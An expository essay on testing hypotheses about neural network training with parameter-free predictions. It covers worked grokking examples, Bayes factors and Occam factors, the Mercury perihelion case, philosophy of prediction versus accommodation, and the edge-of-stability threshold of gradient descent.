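# Testing hypotheses about neural network training with predictions that have no adjustable parameters

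## What it means for a prediction about training to have no adjustable parameters

A prediction about neural network training has no adjustable parameters when nobody can change a number in it after seeing the result. Each number must be a setting the researcher chose before the run, a separate measurement, the result of a derivation, or a constant taken from earlier runs and then held fixed. A researcher who can adjust a constant can usually make a hypothesis fit whatever happened, so such a fit is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

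### How a network trains

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that multiply the signals passing through it. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. At each step the computer works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights a short way in that direction:

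$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights at step $t$, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient (one slope per weight), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length. Many runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. That fraction is usually $\eta$ times a second setting, $\lambda$.

Training also involves chance, because the starting weights are random and so, usually, is the order of the training examples. One number, the seed, fixes all of these random choices. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the outcome varies when nothing else changes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the researcher saves partway through training, so that people can later measure things nobody had thought of during the run.

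A training-dynamics hypothesis is a claim about how and why a network's weights, loss or abilities change during training. In grokking, for instance, some small networks get all their training examples right early on but begin to get unseen examples right only thousands of steps later. A hypothesis about grokking has to explain this delay as well as describe it. One such hypothesis is that weight decay needs time to shrink the weights that store the memorized answers. If so, this should have consequences for when accuracy on unseen examples jumps.

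### Five kinds of quantity

The numbers in a formula for that moment may come from very different sources. Known settings, such as the learning rate, are the least troublesome. The researcher chose the learning rate, so using it in a prediction requires no information about the outcome.

A measured input takes more work, because it has to be measured separately from the result. For example, *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning method for language models, gives a theory of when the learning curve should turn from smooth to oscillating. The predicted point depends only on known settings and a slope that can be measured independently. The study also fits a three-parameter law to its reward curves. Those three numbers come from the same curves the law describes, so they are adjustable parameters, which here means constants fitted to the tested data.

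A calibrated constant is also fitted, but only on some runs. The researcher then freezes it and uses it on other runs, where it is no longer adjustable. Agreement on the original runs is weak evidence because the constant was fitted to them.

The remaining adjustable parameters are the analyst's choices, such as the threshold that defines a "jump", the window for smoothing a noisy curve, and the range of steps included in a fit. These are easy to miss because they don't appear in the formula, but they can change whether the prediction passes the test.

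A network's weights do not count as adjustable parameters in this sense, although engineers call them "parameters" and speak of models with hundreds of billions of them. Gradient descent sets the weights by its own rule, and the person testing a hypothesis cannot change them to make the prediction fit. The weights are part of the system being studied, like the molecules in a gas, which the ideal gas law describes without an adjustable parameter for each molecule. The number of weights is separate from the number of adjustable parameters, so a prediction about an enormous network can have none, and a curve fitted to the loss of a toy network with 200 weights can easily have five.

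### One claim in three versions

An invented example shows the difference in numbers. A small network gets all its training examples right by step 1,000, and its accuracy on unseen examples (its test accuracy) jumps at step 5,000. The learning rate is 0.001 and the weight decay is 1, so decay removes a thousandth of each weight per step. The hypothesis is the one above: the network generalizes once decay has worn down the large weights it used for memorizing. The delay between memorizing and the jump should then be

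$$\text{delay} = \frac{C}{\eta\lambda}$$

for some number $C$.

One researcher picks $C$ to match the observed delay. The delay was 4,000 steps, so $C$ is 4 and the formula gives step 5,000 exactly. If the jump had come at step 3,000, $C$ would have been 2 and the formula would have matched that exactly too.

A colleague keeps the value fixed at 4 and halves the weight decay for a new run. The weights now decay half as fast, so the delay should double to 8,000 steps. The new network finishes memorizing at step 1,200, so the predicted jump is at step 9,200.

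Someone else derives $C$, so the prediction has no fitted number. If weight decay is the only thing still acting on the weights after memorization, their overall size is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ over $t$ steps. This person then measures the size of the weights when memorization ends (say 60, in both runs) and in a separate network that generalized from the start (say 20). The weights have to shrink by a factor of three, which happens when $\eta\lambda t = \ln 3$, so $C = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

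Now let the jump in the new run come at step 9,000.

| Where $C$ comes from | Value of $C$ | Original run: jump at 5,000 | New run: jump at 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted afresh to each run | 4, then 3.9 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Fitted to the original run, then frozen | 4 | 5,000 | 9,200 |
| Derived from two measured sizes | 1.1 | 2,100 | 3,400 |

The frozen formula is off by 200 steps, but it is much better evidence than the refitted formula, whose perfect fit is almost no evidence at all. The jump could have come at step 5,000 or step 20,000, and it came near 9,200, close to where the frozen formula put it. The derived number is badly wrong in both runs, but I don't think the third researcher's effort was wasted. It showed that something in the account of the shrinking is false, even though the delay does grow as decay weakens, as the hypothesis requires. Perhaps the gradient of the loss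 keeps pushing the weights back up.

 

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) rescaled its training curves using only the learning rate, the weight decay and the measured memorization step. Curves from different settings then fell onto one another, but at about 0.24 of the rate that the theory of plain gradient descent gives. A prediction that uses this 0.24 in a further experiment therefore relies on a calibrated constant.

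All three imaginary researchers also chose a definition of "jump". If test accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to 99% between steps 4,000 and 6,000, the jump comes about 1,000 steps later with a threshold of 95% than with a threshold of 50%, a difference five times as large as the frozen formula's error.

### Predictions on record

The frozen prediction deserves credit only if the colleague really did freeze it, and a reader cannot tell that from the finished paper. Researchers register a prediction by recording it, with its criteria for passing and failing, before the relevant data exist or before anyone reads them. For *The norm, not the labels* (2026), which trains networks to stand in for engineering stress calculations, the researchers committed a document to a public repository before each deciding run. In it they fixed the configuration, metrics and criteria, and declared both outcomes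 publishable.

Whether a prediction has adjustable parameters is a separate question from whether it was registered before the experiment. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models that exchange messages, includes both registered and unregistered predictions. One transition point, 0.435 ± 0.03, was registered before the main group experiment. Other predictions were computed using only measurements on single models, with no constants fitted to the group results. However, they were computed after the group experiments, when the results were already known, and the paper states that they were not registered.

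Philosophers of science have long debated how prediction differs from accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an older usage in which a consequence of a theory is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Later writers came to care less about the date and more about whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory. Registering a prediction shows when it was made. Banning adjustable parameters makes it harder to fit the theory to known evidence, but a theorist who knows the answer can still choose an approximation that leads to it.

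A held-out test compares a hypothesis with runs or settings that played no part in forming or calibrating it. Test accuracy is different because it measures performance on unseen examples within a run, and a researcher who has tuned a hypothesis on the test accuracy of every available run has no held-out runs left. Held-out runs can be similar to the original ones, as in *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which reserved three seeds for replication and left those runs unexamined, or they can use another architecture or a much larger network. How different they are matters a good deal because, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes, predictions in deep learning typically hold only within closely related settings.

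A falsifier is a result that researchers say in advance would refute the hypothesis. For the halved weight decay, it might be a jump before step 7,000 or after step 11,500 in most of ten seeds.

### Telling rivals apart

A prediction can have no adjustable parameters and still not help us choose between hypotheses. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes typically spreads its probability about evenly over them before training, so its loss (usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer) starts near $\ln 10$, or 2.3. This value is derived and roughly correct, but it follows from every hypothesis about what happens during training.

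It is just as common for an experiment to separate rival hypotheses that each carry a fitted constant. Suppose a rival hypothesis is that networks generalize a fixed number of passes through the data after memorizing, whatever the weight decay. Both accounts fit the original run, since each has a constant fitted to it. With the weight decay halved, the wearing-down account predicts the jump at step 9,200 and the rival predicts it at step 5,200. If new seeds shift the jump by 300 steps or so, the halved decay is a discriminating condition, a setting in which the rivals' predictions differ by more than the noise. Lowering the decay from 1 to only 0.95 would waste computing time, because the two predictions would then differ by only about 200 steps.

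### Why training suits such tests, and who is calling for them

Training is unusually open to inspection. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit. In many other complex systems, scientists have to infer the equations of motion from observations, but in deep learning the update rule is the equation of motion, and it is written in the code. Researchers can also record every weight, gradient and loss value, and rerun the experiment. The paper identifies complexity as the obstacle: very many weights interact nonlinearly, and nobody has found a simple description of natural data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues therefore hope to describe training through aggregate statistics, such as the loss, rather than follow individual weights.

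They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics, and they want it to make falsifiable quantitative predictions. The theory can rely on interim assumptions about weights and dynamics, provided that someone eventually explains those assumptions from first principles. They say the decisive test for theories of why loss falls as a power of data, model size or compute is whether they can derive the exponent in advance. They concede that no existing framework does this robustly across realistic settings.

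They are less strict in places themselves. They propose a "Discretization Hypothesis", which holds that finite networks approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size typically harms performance while saving resources. They say a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would falsify it. But they don't quantify "general", so a defender could keep disputing whether a given benefit qualifies.

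*Quick paper review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that learning mechanics has so far mostly "retrodicted" known phenomena and has had little practical use apart from rules for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. The objection has some force even against a formula with no free constants, because the theorist knew what result the derivation had to reach, which is the same problem that troubled the philosophers. The remedy is to test the formula in new situations, which take little compute to create when the networks are small.

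Before this dispute, *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) had already listed the formulation and testing of hypotheses among the stages that the field lacked. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers describe in great detail how a model behaves after training but rarely commit beforehand to what it will do. It attributes this to a habit of patching finished models, which it compares to film-makers planning to "fix it in post". Its model of good practice is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match. The predicted length was a measured input taken from the flower, not an adjustable parameter. Collectors found the moth more than four decades later.

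They make an exception for forecasts of a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, which laboratories make routinely. But they give these forecasts only partial credit, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without anyone understanding what drives it. They would measure progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, intervening when a run is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the property.

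They also warn about averaging over random seeds, which treats the differences between runs as noise. Near the point where an ability emerges, runs can fall into separate clusters, and the average may not describe any single run.

Before running their experiments, the developers of Pythia, a suite of language models built for studying training, hypothesized that a model is more likely to memorize text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with refined methods did. Biderman and colleagues count this as a success and praise the decision to improve the methods after the null result instead of dropping the hypothesis. That decision may well have been right, since crude methods do miss real effects. But the same steps would also protect a false hypothesis from rejection. Outsiders could have more easily told the two cases apart if the developers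 had stated in advance how large an effect the first experiments could detect and what result would refute the hypothesis.

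## Why a fitted constant weakens a test

Researchers who name a refuting result in advance also get stronger evidence for the hypothesis if it survives the test. They can use probability theory to calculate how much stronger that evidence is and how much a fitted constant weakens it.

### The calculation

Suppose hypothesis A predicts that some quantity is 50. Measurements of the quantity follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around its true value with a standard error $s$ of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall within 2 units of it. Hypothesis B contains a constant that lets it predict any value from 0 to 100, a range of width $W = 100$, and nothing in B makes one value more likely than another.

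The Bayes factor for A is the probability of the observed result if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. The result can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so the calculation uses probability per unit of that scale, or probability density. If the measurement comes out at exactly 50, its density under A is the height of the bell curve at its peak:

$$\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1}{2 \times 2.507} \approx 0.20$$

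Under B, a total probability of 1 lies evenly over 100 units, so the density is $1/W$, or 0.01. (Measurement error blurs the ends of the range but makes almost no difference in the middle.) The Bayes factor is therefore

$$\frac{1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})}{1/W} = \frac{W}{s\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 20$$

This factor multiplies the odds a person gave before the measurement. Someone who thought A and B equally likely should now give A odds of 20 to 1, and someone who thought B 20 times as likely as A should now think them equally likely.

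Once its constant is set to 50, B fits exactly as well as A, with a density of 0.20 at the result. But B's defenders would have set the constant to 23 if the result had been 23, so in effect they claim a density of 0.20 at every point in the range, which adds up to a total probability of 20. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the claimed density must be divided by 20. The physicist David MacKay, whose reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman appears in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), calls such reductions "Occam factors", after the medieval maxim that favours simpler explanations.

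If the measurement comes out at 56, three standard errors from A's value, the density under A is multiplied by $e^{-3^2/2} \approx 0.011$, while the density under B stays at 0.01. The Bayes factor is $20 \times 0.011 \approx 0.22$, which favours B by about 4.5 to 1. The Bayes factor is 1 at roughly 2.4 standard errors, and at four it favours B by about 150 to 1. It can favour A by at most 20 to 1, but there is no limit to how strongly it can favour B.

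The factor also depends on $W$:

| Width of B's range | Bayes factor for A, result on A's value | Bayes factor for A, result three standard errors away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.2 |

Someone has to choose this width, and the choice can change which hypothesis the evidence favours. The bottom row shows that with $W = 1{,}000$ the evidence still favours A after a miss of three standard errors, although a miss that large would happen only about once in 370 measurements if A were true. Statisticians call the extreme form of this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Berger and Sellke (1987) call the choice of spread "particularly troubling" in a similar calculation, but they don't think the once-in-370 figure is a safer guide, because it makes the evidence against A look much stronger than it is. With $W = 100$, for example, the same miss favours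 B by only 4.5 to 1.

The analyst chooses the width of the range, and that choice can easily decide a close case. In the weight-decay formula for grokking, letting $C$ run from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 10 makes a rival with a derived constant look a hundred times better. The best protection is to choose the range before seeing the result, using any limits on the constant from other evidence, and to report how the Bayes factor changes with the range.

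### The orbit of Mercury

In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) worked through a historical case in which they could limit the effect of this choice. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts a little with each revolution. Seen from Earth, the shift is 5,599 arcseconds per century, or about a degree and a half. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 arcseconds, and the pull of the other planets accounts for another 531. Newton's theory could not easily explain the remaining 43 or so.

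Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed several explanations for the extra advance of Mercury's perihelion. Urbain Leverrier had helped to discover Neptune by working out where an unseen planet must be to disturb Uranus, so people looked for another planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Others proposed rings of matter around the Sun or a slightly flattened Sun. Simon Newcomb suggested in 1895 that gravity might weaken with a power of distance slightly different from 2. Each proposal had a quantity, such as Vulcan's mass or Newcomb's exponent, that its author could adjust to match the observed advance. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, gave the extra advance using the known values of the gravitational constant and the speed of light.

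Jefferys and Berger use an observed advance of 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds per century, which Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity, published in 1921. They interpret his ± 1.4 as a standard error of 2.0. Poor reported Einstein's prediction as 42.9, which is 0.65 standard errors from the observation. The observation's probability density under Einstein's theory is 0.16, compared with a possible maximum of 0.20.

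The "fudged Newtonian" theory, their name for the adjustable rivals taken together, needs a spread of possible values. They centre it on zero because Newton's theory was well established and small departures from it were more believable than large ones. They set its standard deviation to 50 because a disturbance of 100 arcseconds would also have shifted the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to detect. The density at 41.6 is then 0.0056. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0056, using unrounded values, gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of Einstein's theory.

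They then let the spread vary. For a normal curve centred on zero, the factor is at least 27.76 whatever the standard deviation. For any distribution that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides, it is at least 15. The simple formula also gives this lower limit. The allowed distribution that most favours the fudged theory is flat from about −47 to 47, so $W$ is 93 and $W/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ is 18.6, and the small error in Einstein's prediction reduces this to 15.

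The factor depends on the conditions placed on the distribution's shape. If the rival theory allowed only an advance, it would need only the positive half of the range, and the factor would fall by half to about 7.5. Someone who centred the distribution on 42 after seeing the data could bring the factor close to 1. Jefferys and Berger exclude this by asking what a Newtonian would have expected before the measurement. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about astronomers in the 1920s rather than a mathematical result.

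Even a factor of 28.6 would not have persuaded every Newtonian. An astronomer who initially thought the fudged theory ten times likelier than Einstein's would have ended up favouring Einstein's by only about 3 to 1. Much of the evidence against the rival explanations came from checking the values they needed to fit Mercury's orbit against other observations. Nobody confirmed the sightings of Vulcan. Harold Jeffreys argued in 1921 that there was too little matter near the Sun to form the necessary ring. Nineteenth-century instruments would have detected a Sun flattened enough to explain the advance.

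### Good fits and flexible theories

Psychologists have also built many theories with constants to fit. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argue that their colleagues were wrong to treat a close fit to data as a reason to believe such theories. The fit alone doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether any other outcome was likely in the first place.

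A formula with five constants might closely follow a network's loss curve. But most loss curves fall quickly and then flatten, so any formula with that general shape would probably fit this network and the next one too. A reader learns something from the fit only if they know of a plausible curve that the formula could not follow, and know that the loss varies too little between seeds for that curve to be confused with one the formula could follow. Roberts and Pashler recommend first working out how the theory constrains the possible outcomes, then checking whether plausible alternatives would have violated those constraints.

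They also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler responded that the three psychological examples were flawed, and that the other three, including Kepler's laws, were good practice because it was easy to see how the data might have contradicted the theory. Their answer about Kepler is fair, but it makes their historical claim hard to refute, because they can say the same of almost any successful theory. Their advice doesn't depend on the historical claim.

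A model's flexibility is hard to measure. The number of adjustable constants is a poor guide, because a model's tendency to fit also depends on the form of its equations, as Bonifay, Cai and colleagues explain. For example, a sine wave with a single adjustable frequency can pass close to almost any set of points between −1 and 1 if the frequency is high enough. Model flexibility analysis measures the share of all possible data patterns that a model can produce, but Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) reject it as unreliable in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*.

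One hypothesis can be more flexible than another even when neither has a constant to fit. Jefferys and Berger give the example of a friend, known for pranks, who tosses heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to give this result and a fair coin had a 1 in 32 chance, so the evidence favours the two-headed coin by 32 to 1. A fitted constant weakens a test because it spreads a hypothesis's predictions over more outcomes, and any other vagueness weakens it in the same way.

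### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that a hypothesis passes a severe test when it agrees with the data and very probably would have agreed less well if it were false. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) draws on Roberts and Pashler for a similar requirement, that the theory could plausibly have failed.

Mayo (2008) argues that whether researchers may cite the data they used to build a hypothesis as support for it should depend on the severity of the test. Others had wanted to forbid this altogether. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used to construct a hypothesis could not support it because they had no chance of refuting it. Mayo's counterexample, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the average test score of a class. Whatever the students' scores are, the average a teacher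 calculates from them will fit them. But a wrong average would not have fitted, so the claim about the average has passed an extremely severe test.

The same distinction applies to the researcher who chose $C = 4$ to match one grokking run. The researcher would have found a value of $C$ that fit whatever the delay was, so the run provides no evidence that weight decay causes the delay. It is strong evidence only that the delay multiplied by the learning rate and the weight decay was 4 in that run.

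Severity also depends on how many hypotheses the researcher tried, which the Bayes factor calculation above leaves out. The encyclopedia describes a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced some. If each of twenty independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Someone who tries twenty combinations of threshold and smoothing window on a training curve runs a similar risk, and will tend to publish only the combination that worked. Mayo (2014) lists "tuning on the signal" and data peeking among the practices suspected for this reason, and extends the discussion to simulation and machine learning.

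Bayesians and severe testers can disagree about the same measurement. If B's range is 1,000 units wide, a measurement three standard errors from A's value gives a Bayes factor of 2.2 in favour of A. A severe tester would still consider this a poor result for A, however badly B does. The Bayes factor only ranks the hypotheses being compared, and both may be false. This is a serious limitation in a young field, where nobody may have thought of the right explanation yet.

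### Does prediction beat accommodation?

Astronomers had known about the unexplained part of Mercury's precession for decades when Einstein derived it. People have long disagreed about whether deriving a known fact counts for less than predicting a new one. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising fact by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not sway scientists.

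The philosopher John Worrall thinks that it doesn't matter when a result was discovered. On his account, a result supports a theory if it follows from the theory's core, which may leave some constants open, without an assumption tailored to that result. Ancient astronomers already knew that the planets sometimes appear to move backward across the sky, but this motion still supported Copernicus's theory because it follows directly from watching other planets from a moving Earth. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needed extra circles adjusted to produce it.

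His account also explains how a fitted constant affects the evidence. When sodium light passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark fringes, and a physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from their spacing. The fringes then support the wave theory with that particular wavelength, but only if the wave theory has separate support. As Steele and Werndl explain Worrall's view, data that fix a free parameter can favour one version of a theory over others, but this support does not extend to the general theory. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result does support the general theory.

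Patrick Maher's thought experiment seems to show that timing matters after all. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites them, and predicts heads for the next. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person about the last toss, and Maher's explanation is that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. In Marc Lange's version, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, and the second person's advantage nearly vanishes because anyone can see the pattern. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher never identifies a scientifically significant way in which timing matters.

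For Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the danger in accommodation is that a theorist may fit the noise in the data along with the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the theorist's methods fail to guard against this. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data:

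$$\text{score} = \ln \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best fit}) - k$$

Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. In the example with A and B, the penalty for B's constant is one unit on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of $e \approx 2.7$, and the criterion favours B once the result is more than 1.4 standard errors from A's value. The Bayes factor with $W = 100$ penalized B by a factor of 20 and favoured it only beyond 2.4 standard errors. Akaike's criterion avoids the awkward choice of $W$, but it estimates accuracy on future data rather than assessing which hypothesis is true.

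Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny predicted part of the data, and Annie saw all of it before she built her theory. If they propose the same theory, or if a reader can calculate and compare the scores of their theories, it makes no difference that Penny made predictions. If the reader doesn't know how they built their theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science resembles each case. They also complained that Mayo, in dealing with accommodation, used different definitions of severity for different examples. Mayo replied that they had misread her criterion.

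The philosopher Colin Howson denies that prediction has any special virtue, but his argument supports the warning about fitted constants. A theory with its constant set to one particular value makes a stronger claim than the theory with the constant left open, so it can't have been more probable beforehand. If the theory and its rival started out equally probable, the version with the fitted value therefore started out less probable than the rival. This is the same penalty as the division by $W$, expressed in prior probabilities.

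Worrall seems right about a formula whose derivation is public and leaves nothing to adjust, since a reader can check the derivation without knowing when it was written. Few claims about training are like this. Readers usually can't see which thresholds a researcher tried and abandoned, so they are in the position of Hitchcock and Sober's uninformed reader, for whom a prediction recorded in advance is useful evidence.

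### Good physics has fitted constants too

A theory with a fitted constant can still be tested if the same constant applies to many independent results. Some of the data fix its value, and the remaining results are real tests. Nobody has derived the gravitational constant, for example, so it has to be measured, and Einstein's prediction for Mercury used it. But physicists did not obtain its value from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that the prediction explained, and the same value has to work for the other planets and for falling objects on Earth.

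In the first example, suppose researchers fit B's constant to one measurement with a standard error of 2 and then freeze it. The constant has the same standard error, so B predicts the next measurement with a spread of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}$, or 2.8. If that measurement lands on the predicted value, its density under B is 0.14, which is 14 times the density under a hypothesis that still allows anything in a range of 100. If they had fitted the constant to ten measurements, the factor would be 19, almost as large as the factor for A, which has no constant. Researchers who freeze a constant on some training runs can therefore test it fairly on others, although if the frozen value is close to a rival's prediction, they still need a condition in which the two hypotheses predict different results.

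The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both had fitted constants, and both gave astronomers a new planet to look for, but astronomers found only Neptune. A defender of Vulcan could still have changed its proposed mass and orbit after every failed search, much like the researcher who refits $C$ to every run.

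## The stability threshold of gradient descent

The stability threshold of gradient descent depends only on the learning rate, so its formula has no constants to fit. The threshold is a limit on sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Above it, gradient descent oscillates with growing steps. The formula is a textbook result, but what networks do when they reach the threshold was unexpected. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain this behaviour and compared them on the same training runs, with almost no parameters to tune.

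### Deriving the threshold

Take a single weight $x$ and a loss shaped like a bowl, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. The slope at $x$ is $Sx$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta S x_t = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t$$

Every step multiplies $x$ by the same factor. If $\eta S$ is between 0 and 1, the weight slides towards the bottom of the bowl. If $\eta S$ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight jumps across the bottom and lands closer to it each time. If $\eta S$ is more than 2, the weight lands further away each time. The threshold is therefore $S = 2/\eta$.

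With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies the oscillation by −0.9, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. At a sharpness of 210, the factor is −1.1, and the oscillation becomes 117 times as large over the same number of steps.

A real network has many weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Near the current weights, the loss is roughly a bowl in many dimensions, so the one-weight calculation applies separately along each eigenvector.

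### What networks do at the threshold

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors reported, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, that the sharpness of real networks rose during training until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability. Their results differ from the calculation, which suggests that training fails unless the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

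In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a learning rate of 0.01. At around step 2,900 the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillation died down. This cycle repeated, and at around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200.

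The bowl calculation correctly gives the level of the plateau, but it can't explain why sharpness hovers there, because a bowl's curvature never changes. It does rule out the idea that each network has a natural sharpness at which it settles. If it did, halving the learning rate would leave the plateau unchanged, whereas the threshold formula requires it to double.

Momentum gives another check. An optimizer with momentum steps along a running average of gradients, $m_{t+1} = \beta m_t + (1-\beta)\nabla L(w_t)$. Exactly at the threshold, $x$ and $m$ both change sign at every step and keep their size. Putting $m_t = -m_{t+1}$ into the averaging rule gives $m_{t+1} = (1-\beta)Sx_t/(1+\beta)$, and $x$ only flips exactly if $\eta m_{t+1} = 2x_t$. The threshold is then

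$$S = \frac{2(1+\beta)}{\eta(1-\beta)}$$

For the common setting $\beta = 0.9$, the threshold is $38/\eta$, nineteen times the value without momentum. (Some versions of momentum leave out the factor $1-\beta$ on the new gradient, which makes the threshold $3.8/\eta$.) The 2021 paper also checked this, and the sharpness settled at the shifted threshold.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, tested the same formula with Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step length for each weight. After they rescaled the sharpness to account for those step lengths, it stayed within a few percent of $38/\eta$ on all three networks. They also derive a correction for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which lowers the threshold by a fraction $\eta\zeta/2$, where $\zeta$ is the decay setting. But in the AdamW run they feature, $\eta$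 is $10^{-5}$ and $\zeta$ is 10, so the correction is only 0.005%. Fluctuations of a few percent would hide a correction this small, so the run agrees with the uncorrected formula as well as it does with the corrected one.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

The bowl calculation leaves out how the shape of the loss changes from place to place. The loss can resemble a valley that gets narrower, and so steeper-sided, towards one end. At a distance $x$ from the valley floor, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$ higher than on the floor. Because $S$ is smaller where the valley is wider, the downhill direction partway up a wall points towards the wide end as well as towards the floor.

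In symbols, let $\bar w$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the steepest direction and $x$ the current distance from the centre along $u$. The gradient at the network's actual weights is then

$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + xS\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w)$$

The term $\nabla L(\bar w)$ is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The term $xSu$ drives the weights back across the valley and changes sign whenever $x$ does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and $\nabla S$ is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. This term does not cancel, because $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the valley. Every step moves the weights a little towards lower sharpness, and doubling the width of the oscillation quadruples the effect.

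Damian, Nichani and Lee used this term in 2023 to explain the hovering. When the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows until it pushes the sharpness back below $2/\eta$. The oscillation then shrinks, and the sharpness climbs again. Standard analyses of gradient descent stop at second derivatives, so this feedback doesn't appear in them.

### Fixing the size of the oscillation

The detailed motion is hard to calculate, especially when several directions oscillate at once and affect each other. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe only its average. Averaging the gradient over the oscillation removes the term that changes sign and leaves a smooth path, which they call the central flow:

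$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, and one unit of time is one step of gradient descent. At this point someone could easily have fitted $\sigma^2$ to the observed training run. Cohen and colleagues instead solve for it. At the edge of stability the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, so its rate of change along the path has to be zero, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ makes it zero:

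$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets measure how far two directions agree, so the numerator is large when a step that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. Suppose $\langle\nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle$ is 3 and $\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$ is 60,000, with a learning rate of 0.01. Plain descent would raise the sharpness by $0.01 \times 3 = 0.03$ per step. The formula gives $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$, a typical swing of 0.01, which lowers the sharpness by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 0.0001 \times 60{,}000 = 0.03$ per step.

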